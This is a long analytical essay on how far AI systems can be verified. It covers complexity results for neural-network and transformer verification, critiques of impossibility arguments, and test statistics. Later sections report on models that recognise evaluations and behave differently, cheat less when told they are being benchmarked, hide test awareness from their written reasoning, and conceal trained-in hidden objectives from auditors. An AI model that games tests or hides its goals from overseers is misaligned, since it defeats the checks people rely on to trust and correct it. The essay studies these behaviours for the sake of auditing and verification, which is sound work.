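Real machines have finite memory, so an algorithm can in principle answer every question about what they will do. A deterministic machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it has run for 2ᵐ steps without opening the safe, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so the safe will stay shut. If the machine receives inputs while it runs, the algorithm can instead find the answer by searching all the states the machine can reach.

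A system with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has over 100 billion bits. Finiteness therefore helps in practice only if a verifier can avoid checking the states one by one.

### What a time limit buys

Deployed systems usually limit how long a program may run, so a gatekeeper can settle every case by running the program up to the limit of T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that reads the code instead cannot answer faster.

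Let D be a checker that always gives the right answer about any program and any limit T. The proof uses the same kind of program that defeated the gatekeepers in Pérez-Acle's simulations: a program d that runs D on d's own code and the limit T, and then does the opposite of the verdict. Since D is always right, its answer must come too late for d to act on it within T steps. On an ordinary computer, running D inside another program costs at most a constant factor, so

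c(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀,

where t is the time D takes on this program, ℓ is the length of D's input, and c and c₀ do not depend on T. D therefore needs nearly the whole budget, up to a constant factor.

The program d is short because its code only has to contain D and the number T, which takes about log₂ T bits to write. A limit of a trillion steps adds only 40 bits to the program but forces D to run for roughly a trillion steps. Unlike the NP-hardness results, this bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

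A sandbox that runs the program for T steps and blocks any attempt to open the safe also takes about T steps. So a check faster than the sandbox on every program must sometimes abstain or make a mistake. A gatekeeper loses little by abstaining on d itself.

The theorem does not rule out short certificates. A supplier might work for a trillion steps and then hand over evidence that the gatekeeper can check quickly. Pérez-Acle leaves open whether such evidence could exist for every compliant program and every violating one. If it did, every problem solvable in exponential time would be in NP.

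### Programs that fit in m bits

Pérez-Acle applies the theorem to finite memory by setting T = 2ᵐ, and concludes that a checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps. This is correct for programs whose code is about m bits long, but it does not follow for programs that run in m bits of memory, which are the subject of the objection about finite machines. This criticism does not come from a published critique, so the full reasoning follows.

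Suppose d, with T = 2ᵐ, used at most m bits of memory. D always stops, so d eventually gets D's answer. It gets the answer within 2ᵐ steps, because a longer run would repeat a state and never finish. But then d can act on the answer before the deadline and make D wrong. So if D is always right, d needs more than m bits. Pérez-Acle uses the same reasoning to prove that a checker for all m-bit programs must use more than m − c bits of memory, where c is a constant that depends on the checker's code. d contains such a checker, which is why it doesn't fit in m bits.

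For programs that do stay within m bits, and whose code is also about m bits long, deciding whether they ever open the safe is PSPACE-complete. A proof that this takes 2ᵐ steps would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE are different, which is far more than the budget theorem establishes. Most complexity theorists expect the worst case to take exponential time, so the practical warning may well be right, but for these programs it is a conjecture.

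Individual programs can be much easier to verify. For example, the program from the previous section that adds 2 to a counter forever has the same three-step proof no matter how many bits the counter has.

### One finite system and all finite systems

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that any single finite machine is decidable, but argues that an AI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration, and that no algorithm can provide one. The argument relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

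A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a list of towns and the roads that connect them. A first-order sentence describes the objects using "for every", "there is", "and", "or" and "not", as in "every town has a road to another town". Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that the sentences true in every finite structure do not form a confirmable set.

The proof describes a run of a Turing machine as a grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each tape cell. For any machine M, it constructs a sentence stating that the first row shows M's starting position, each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and M halts in some row. A finite grid can satisfy this sentence if and only if M halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if M never halts, and no general procedure can confirm non-halting for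 every machine that never halts.

Each structure is finite, but the theorem covers structures of every size, so the class it covers is infinite. A deployed system is a single structure, or a limited range of them if its surroundings vary, and Gumbau Mezquita states in a corollary that exhaustive search can settle the question for any single structure. Rewriting its own code does not give a machine more memory, which answers the objection that self-modification could turn the system into any other configuration. Every version that fits in m bits is already among the 2ᵐ states, and if the system acquires more hardware, m grows but is still finite.

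Gumbau Mezquita also has a theorem about fixed environments, the other half of a finite version of the trilemma. It assumes that alignment specifications need partial fixed-point logic, which can express every property checkable with polynomial memory. Deciding such properties is PSPACE-hard, so if P ≠ PSPACE, no verifier for all of them is sound, complete and tractable.

That much is right, but the theorem also includes the stronger claim that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. The assumption rules out only polynomial time, and PSPACE-hardness alone cannot exclude sub-exponential methods. Suppose an algorithm solves a PSPACE-complete problem in 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the question. If we pad every question with blanks until its length is N = n², the problem is still PSPACE-complete, because adding blanks is quick, but the same algorithm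 now solves it in about 2^√N steps. For N = 2,500 this is 2⁵⁰ steps, or 13 days at a billion steps a second, whereas 2²⁵⁰⁰ steps would never finish in practice.

Not every requirement needs such a powerful logic. Given a list of all the states of a machine and the moves between them, checking that the safe never opens takes time roughly proportional to the length of the list. The check is slow because the list has 2ᵐ entries, not because the requirement is hard to express.

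A complexity class describes how difficulty grows over an infinite family of questions and does not determine how hard any one of them is. Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any monitor to search. The hardness results for chess concern boards of every size, and ordinary chess is one finite case. People have exhaustively solved all its positions with seven or fewer pieces.

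### A logical formula as a neural network

A feed-forward network has no loops, so checking one is easier in theory than checking a general machine with the same memory. It is still hard in the worst case. The original argument, on which Agarwal's trilemma relies, comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, who turn a logical formula into a network. Take the formula

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z).

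Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with the terms a, b and c becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The two clauses here are

c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z),

c₂ = 1 − ReLU(x + y − z − 1).

Suppose the network outputs c₁ + c₂ and the safe opens if the output reaches 2. When x and y are 1 and z is 0, the first clause is true and the second is false, so the output is 1 and the safe stays shut. When x is 1 and y and z are 0, both clauses are true and the safe opens. With n clauses, the safe opens when the output reaches n, so finding an input that opens it means finding values of the variables that make the formula true. This is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete.

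The construction also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, the terms of any three-term clause add up to 1.5, so every clause gives 1 and every formula looks true. Katz and colleagues try to exclude such inputs by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small ε for each input x. But this sum is 0 at x = 0.5, so the 2017 version of the proof still allows such inputs.

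Subtracting x − ReLU(2x − 1) from the output for each input x fixes this. This quantity is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the output can reach n only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The conclusion holds even without this fix, since *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for simple specifications and networks with a single layer.

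### Finding a violation and proving there is none

An input that causes a violation is evidence that anyone can check by running the network on it. But the input might need so many decimal places that it can't be checked quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete* avoids this problem by using the pattern of which ReLU units are on and which are off as the evidence instead. For a fixed pattern, the network is linear, so linear programming can quickly determine whether a bad input exists. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore in NP, and because it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

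Proving that there is no violation is coNP-complete. The obvious proof checks every pattern of units, of which a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰. Cleverer proofs are often far shorter. But if NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, no proof system gives every safe network a proof that is both short and quick to check. Then, for some safe networks, even an AI that is excellent at writing proofs could not write such a proof.

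### What the tools handle

Katz and colleagues verified properties of real networks despite the problem's worst-case hardness. They tested their solver, Reluplex, on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Reluplex splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only for units where it has to, and it never needed more than 69 nested splits. It proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead, but it ran out of time on some properties.

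The time Reluplex needed depended heavily on the size of the region. Around one test point, it took 6 seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 never changed the network's advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

Verification tools now compete every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems, including these:

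| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Collision avoidance |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Tests for verifiers |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Generating a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Labelling small images |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Labelling photographs |
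| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Labelling small images |

Entrants were given these problems but did not necessarily solve them. A network with many parameters is also easier to verify than its size suggests when only a few inputs can vary. Many of the properties are local. For VGG-16, the verifier has to show that changing certain pixels of one photograph, within limits, does not change the label. Even a perfect score would not show what the network does with other photographs.

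A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got nothing for no answer, so it was better to abstain when in doubt. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on a network's outputs and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. PyRAT, which came third, is complete for ReLU networks if it has enough time. Under a deadline, a complete method still abstains on whatever it has not finished. SobolBox, which came last, samples inputs, and its developer describes its verdicts that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound".

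The organisers generally do not know the right answers. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. Otherwise, the organisers side with the tools that found no violation. This rule reflects the difference between NP and coNP. If every tool wrongly reported that a property held, the scoring would not reveal the mistake.

### Transformers

The vision transformers in the competition had two or three layers and labelled about 60% of images correctly. Their proposers made them small because transformers are so hard to verify. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as those vision transformers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) describes transformers as "largely out of reach" of the tools that work on feed-forward networks.

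The theoretical results are also worse for transformers than for ReLU networks. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all. This is undecidable for the idealised transformers common in theoretical work. It becomes decidable if the model stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real models do, but in some settings it is still NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have evidence that can be checked in exponential time. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* proves that, for simplified transformers in which each attention head attends to a single position, deciding whether two models are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take an exponential amount of memory.

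These bounds depend on letting inputs be far longer than the description of the model. A deployed language model has a maximum input length. If that length counts as part of the system's size, anyone can check a proposed bad input by running the model on it once, so the search for an input that produces a bad response is in NP, as it is for a ReLU network. Verification may still be intractable, because NP-complete problems can be too hard to solve with billions of parameters. The NP result also covers only a single response, and an agent that calls the model repeatedly can take in much more text than fits in one input.

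### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verification becomes intractable when people need it most. More capable AI systems could do more harm if they failed, so the failure rate that society will tolerate falls towards zero. According to Yao, checking that a system meets such a low rate becomes coNP-complete once the system's expressiveness passes a sharp threshold.

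The first half is reasonable, but the theorems behind the second half have serious problems. The objections below apply to the version of 9 June 2025 and do not come from a published critique.

The hardness proof turns a formula in m variables into a system that acts unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for every input, which is coNP-complete to decide. If the formula is false for even one of the 2ᵐ inputs, the failure rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof works for any tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ. But for these systems, a failure rate below 2⁻ᵐ means no failures at all, so the theorem is about perfect safety, like the results on ReLU networks.

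Yao's plain-language summary nevertheless applies the result to a tolerance of one error in a million. One in a million is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 19, and a system with 19 input bits has 524,288 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Larger systems can be tested by sampling. If testers draw inputs independently from the deployment distribution, 4.6 million tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. The number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion to the tolerated failure rate, not exponentially with m.

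Yao answers that a capable system with the wrong goals may search for the rare inputs on which it can do harm, in which case its failure rate on ordinary inputs is the wrong measure. This is a good reason to want perfect safety in some settings, but it does not prove that lower standards are intractable to check.

The capability threshold does not hold up. Verification is supposed to be manageable while m < ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1, where n is apparently the size of the system, and to become coNP-complete once m reaches that value. For n = 1,000, the threshold is 11 bits, or 2,048 inputs. Trying every input is still easy at that size, and it takes polynomial time for any m up to a fixed multiple of log₂ n. The proof of the theorem never derives the threshold, and an appendix restates it with a slightly different formula and no proof.

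Two other theorems fail on simple examples:

- Yao hides a system's bad behaviour behind a cryptographic function with a secret key and claims that checking the system takes exponential effort. But the system misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the problem only about once in a million tries.
- Yao claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. But one possible technique is to replace every system with one that always gives the same safe answer. This is useless, but it works on every system.

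### Rare policies and trained ones

Yao also argues that safe policies are extremely rare, where a policy is a rule that assigns an output to each input. There are 2^(2ᵐ) ways to assign a yes or no to each input of m bits. If exactly one is safe, the safe fraction for m = 10 is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

The number depends on the assumption that only one policy is safe. Suppose instead that on ten of the 1,024 inputs one of the two answers is harmful, and that either answer is acceptable on the rest. Then one policy in 1,024 is safe.

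The safe settings of a ReLU network's parameters do not always have measure zero, contrary to a related theorem, which would imply that a random choice is almost never safe. For example, take a network that outputs ReLU(wx + b) for x between 0 and 1, and call it unsafe only if the output exceeds 10. Every setting with w and b between 0 and 1 is safe because the output never exceeds 2, and these settings fill a square, which has positive area. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met a tolerance of 1%. This is also evidence against the theorem, since none would be expected to meet it if the safe settings had measure zero.

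Even where safe policies are rare, how hard they are to find depends on the search method. Exactly one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ policies that map ten bits to one bit always returns the first bit, yet a small network can easily learn it from examples. Every useful skill is rare among all possible policies, and the purpose of training is to find such policies. Yao tries to cover training with a theorem that the training path almost never meets the safe set, but one of the theorem's axioms is that training paths almost never meet sets that thin. Ordinary gradient descent can get arbitrarily close to a single point, the thinnest possible set, if the training objective leads there.

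The same reply gives no reason to think that training will find a safe policy. Successful training also produced the video-game agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The important quantity is how often training yields an unsafe policy that scores as well as a safe one. This depends on the data, the objective and the training method, and Yao's count includes none of them.

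## How much can be learned from behaviour and from weights

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so the people who decide whether to deploy one rely on weaker evidence. They test how the model behaves, and with white-box access they can also examine its weights and activations. This evidence can limit how often a bad system passes or a good one fails, and researchers have measured some of these error rates.

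### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers draw n uses independently from the same distribution. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If every test is clean, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n.

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which still allows a million failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests. Certainty may require a black-box verifier to try every possible input.

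The 95% describes the testing method rather than the particular system tested. A system that fails more than 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. A pass is also weaker evidence when good candidates are rare. If a developer tests 100 versions that each fail 0.1% of the time, about five will pass, and the developer may deploy one of them.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If testers produce 3,000 tests by rewording 100 scenarios, they may learn little more than they would from 100 tests, and 100 tests with no failures lower the bound only to 3%.

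Finally, the tests must come from the same distribution as real use. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind that the testers left out. The system might fail on all of them, so after 3,000 tests without a failure the bound is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%, or 11 million failures in a billion uses. More tests that leave out the same kind of use cannot bring the bound below 1%.

Testers can narrow an accidental gap like this by sampling from records of real use. The gap is much harder to close if the system can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each. In the worst case, the testers have left out every kind of real use, and a clean test record gives no bound on failures in real use.

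### Models that recognise tests

Researchers measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it transcripts of conversations and asking which came from a test. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tried this on nine leading models, and the best scored 0.83.

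Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, many of them from newer tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

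The scores depend on which questions and transcripts are used. The choice of questions changed a model's score by up to 0.08, and the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by other models. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly.

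A high AUROC is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing tests by recognising them. Suppose some detail appears in a fifth of real conversations and in no test. A system that misbehaves only when it sees this detail passes every test and fails in 20% of real conversations, although the detail alone gives an AUROC of 0.6. Conversely, a system with an AUROC of 0.89 may misbehave during testing if a few tests look completely real to it. A verifier mainly needs to know whether real conversations contain any sign that the tests lack.

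Testers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for two versions of Claude Opus. When AISI asked after the interaction, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

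A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines the test only if that awareness changes what the model does. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs of this in audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. Without those estimates, nobody can correct the audit results for this effect.

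In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the sentence was added, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Someone who saw only the runs with the sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate without it by a factor of about five.

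peralice calls these results very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. On a wider set of similar tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against 30% for the next best model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so its good record on tasks designed to catch cheating did not carry over.

However, Donnelly and colleagues cite research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. The size of the effect seems to vary between models, and a tester cannot assume it is zero.

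### Arvan's argument that tests cannot reveal goals

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that tests would fail even without any of these problems. In a 2025 opinion piece for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie.

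All of the model's outputs before that date fit both functions. However much evidence researchers collect, infinitely many misaligned functions will fit it equally well. Arvan concludes that nobody can know whether a model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves, and that alignment is "a fool's errand".

The argument draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A stone is "grue" if it is green and has been examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and has not been. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the same observations seem to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined later will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. The first version of Agarwal's paper made a related point about systems that behave alike in tests but have different internal goals.

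Goodman's puzzle applies to all reasoning from observed cases to new ones, which suggests that Arvan's argument proves too much. The record of a bridge that has stood for 50 years fits both the hypothesis that it will keep standing and the hypothesis that it will collapse next Tuesday. If two hypotheses that fit the same data were always equally credible, engineers would have no reason to expect the bridge to keep standing, and AI would not be a special problem.

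The argument has a gap, because showing that other functions fit the data does not show that no evidence can favour one function over another. This objection does not come from a published critique. The number of functions does not determine how probable each one is. Someone could give the truthful function a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among infinitely many functions that switch at different dates, giving 0.05 to the first, 0.025 to the second and so on. Arvan also accepts that infinitely many aligned functions fit the data, so counting functions does not favour either side.

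Arvan's conclusion depends on functions that switch being likely. He argues that they are, because a system with misaligned goals would do best to hide them until it could act on them. This makes a switch on gaining power far more plausible than a bridge collapsing next Tuesday for no reason. But the argument rests on a claim about how AI systems reason, and evidence can count for or against that claim.

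Testers also do not have to wait for the date, because a language model typically learns it from its input, and they can write there that the year is 2030. Convincingly simulating control of critical infrastructure is harder, and if the model detects the simulation, its behaviour may be poor evidence of what it would do with real power. This part of Arvan's argument still holds, because the situations that matter most are also the hardest to imitate convincingly.

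Nobody can know other people's goals with certainty, so the argument seems to apply to humans too. Arvan accepts the comparison and thinks societies can get "adequately aligned" behaviour from AI only the way they get it from people, through police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and correct those who misbehave.

This reply weakens his conclusion. If people can adequately align a system's behaviour without knowing its goals for certain, then alignment in the sense of reliably good behaviour is not a fool's errand. Deterrence also depends on induction, because it assumes that systems that have responded to penalties so far will keep responding to them. In Arvan's own example, the model starts to lie once it has power over humanity, when the police could no longer deter it.

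One difference between people and AI systems still helps Arvan's case. People have a long record of what happens when someone gains power, and they know something about how others think from their own minds. That record is evidence, even if it is not always reassuring. As Arvan points out, no language model has ever had power over humanity, so there is no comparable record for AI.

### What access to the weights adds

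In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. The fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so testers would have needed to run about 27 billion for a 95% chance of seeing it. The cause was a few missing entries in a lookup table. An engineer who compared the table with its design could have found the missing entries without doing any divisions.

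White-box access to a network offers the same advantage in principle. Fixed weights determine what the network will do with every input, including inputs that testers cannot produce. A network that starts lying after a certain date must contain some mechanism that responds to the date, which a truthful network doesn't need. Arvan's two functions can therefore differ in the weights even while their outputs are the same. For small networks, formal proofs can make full use of this information.

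The weights of a large network are hard to interpret because there is no design to compare them with. Training produces billions of numbers without any record of what each one does, so researchers have to work out which patterns matter.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record a model's activations, the values it computes internally, for two kinds of input, and look for a weighted sum of those values that separates the two. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used such probes to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two sets of prompts, but not that a model took any particular prompt for a test.

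Donnelly and colleagues studied that harder question. They modified an open model so that it would add a certain symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and rarely mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. The best version of each method gave these median AUROCs across four sets of prompts:

- Linear probes: 0.66.
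- The Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce: 0.72.
- Activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations: 0.63.

These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, since they come from the best of many versions. On one of the four sets, all three methods performed close to chance. The symbol is also an imperfect sign of recognition. It appeared mostly on questions that looked like an exam and much less often on safety tests, even though the original model often commented on the intent behind the safety tests. The methods may therefore do better or worse on recognition that arises naturally.

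A newer kind of tool describes activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model turns an activation into text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

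Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could help rebuild an activation and still mislead a human reader, so a verifier that relies on one needs independent confirmation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks fully, towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

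Lindsey also explained that the tools are becoming more necessary because models are doing more of their thinking internally, so a verifier that reads only their text will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade, and that researchers poorly understand the limits of many of them.

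Under standard cryptographic assumptions, much better tools would still miss some planted behaviours, because no efficient method can find them, even with full access to the weights.

### Blind audits

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a hidden problem and seeing whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give answers it predicted the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even when they were worse for users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

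The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found its hidden objective, using interpretability tools, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and did not find the objective.

This suggests that access helps, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the weights may not explain their success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that AI auditors given their text descriptions could sometimes identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data.

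Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran the exercise on a much larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. A run succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

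The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. The tool used another model to write many varied openings, had the target continue them as plain text outside the chat format, and passed the results to the agent.

White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, reduced success across all the models to 22.3%.

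Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced useful evidence did not always help the agent. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, could not pick out the relevant evidence, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A more capable auditor might learn more with the same tools, so the results do not measure how much information the weights contain.

Repeating an audit also helps less than the average success rate suggests. The best tool succeeded in about 58% of runs overall, but in about 85% of runs on the half of the models that had learned from descriptions, which implies only about 31% on the other half. If every run had an independent 58% chance of success, three runs would all miss the behaviour about 7% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because repeated audits of a difficult model may fail for the same reason each time.

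Unlike a real auditor, the agent in these experiments knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it did not have to decide whether there was anything to find. Because the benchmark contains no clean models to audit, it cannot show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

### Measured losses of soundness and completeness

The table treats each method as a verifier that certifies a system when it detects no problem. "Bad" and "good" refer to the problem that method is meant to detect.

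| Evidence | How often a bad system passes | How often a good system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent tests drawn from real use | At most 5%, if "bad" means failing in more than 0.1% of uses | 26%, for a system that fails in 0.01% of uses |
| The same tests, if the system can recognise them | Up to 100% | 26%, for a system that behaves the same in tests and real use |
| One AuditBench run with the best tool | 42% | Not measured |
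| The best detector of silent test recognition | About 80%, if the verifier limits false alarms to 5% | 5%, by choice of threshold |

The 26% in the first row is the chance that a system which fails once in 10,000 uses will fail at least once in 3,000 tests. When the specification allows a small failure rate, testing therefore loses some completeness as well as some soundness.

The last row gives rough error rates, converted from the Jacobian lens's AUROC of 0.72 by assuming that its scores follow two normal distributions with equal variance. With a different threshold, the detector would miss about a third of the cases and raise false alarms on about a third of the rest. A formal proof is sound relative to its specification, but a verifier that requires one would have to reject every large language model in use.

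A developer can reduce the number of bad systems that pass by requiring each system to pass several kinds of check, but this also rejects more good systems. The extra checks help less when they miss the same bad systems. For example, a model that detects tests, but whose written reasoning doesn't mention them, could pass both a behavioural test and a review of that reasoning. Passing the review would then add little to the evidence from the behavioural test.
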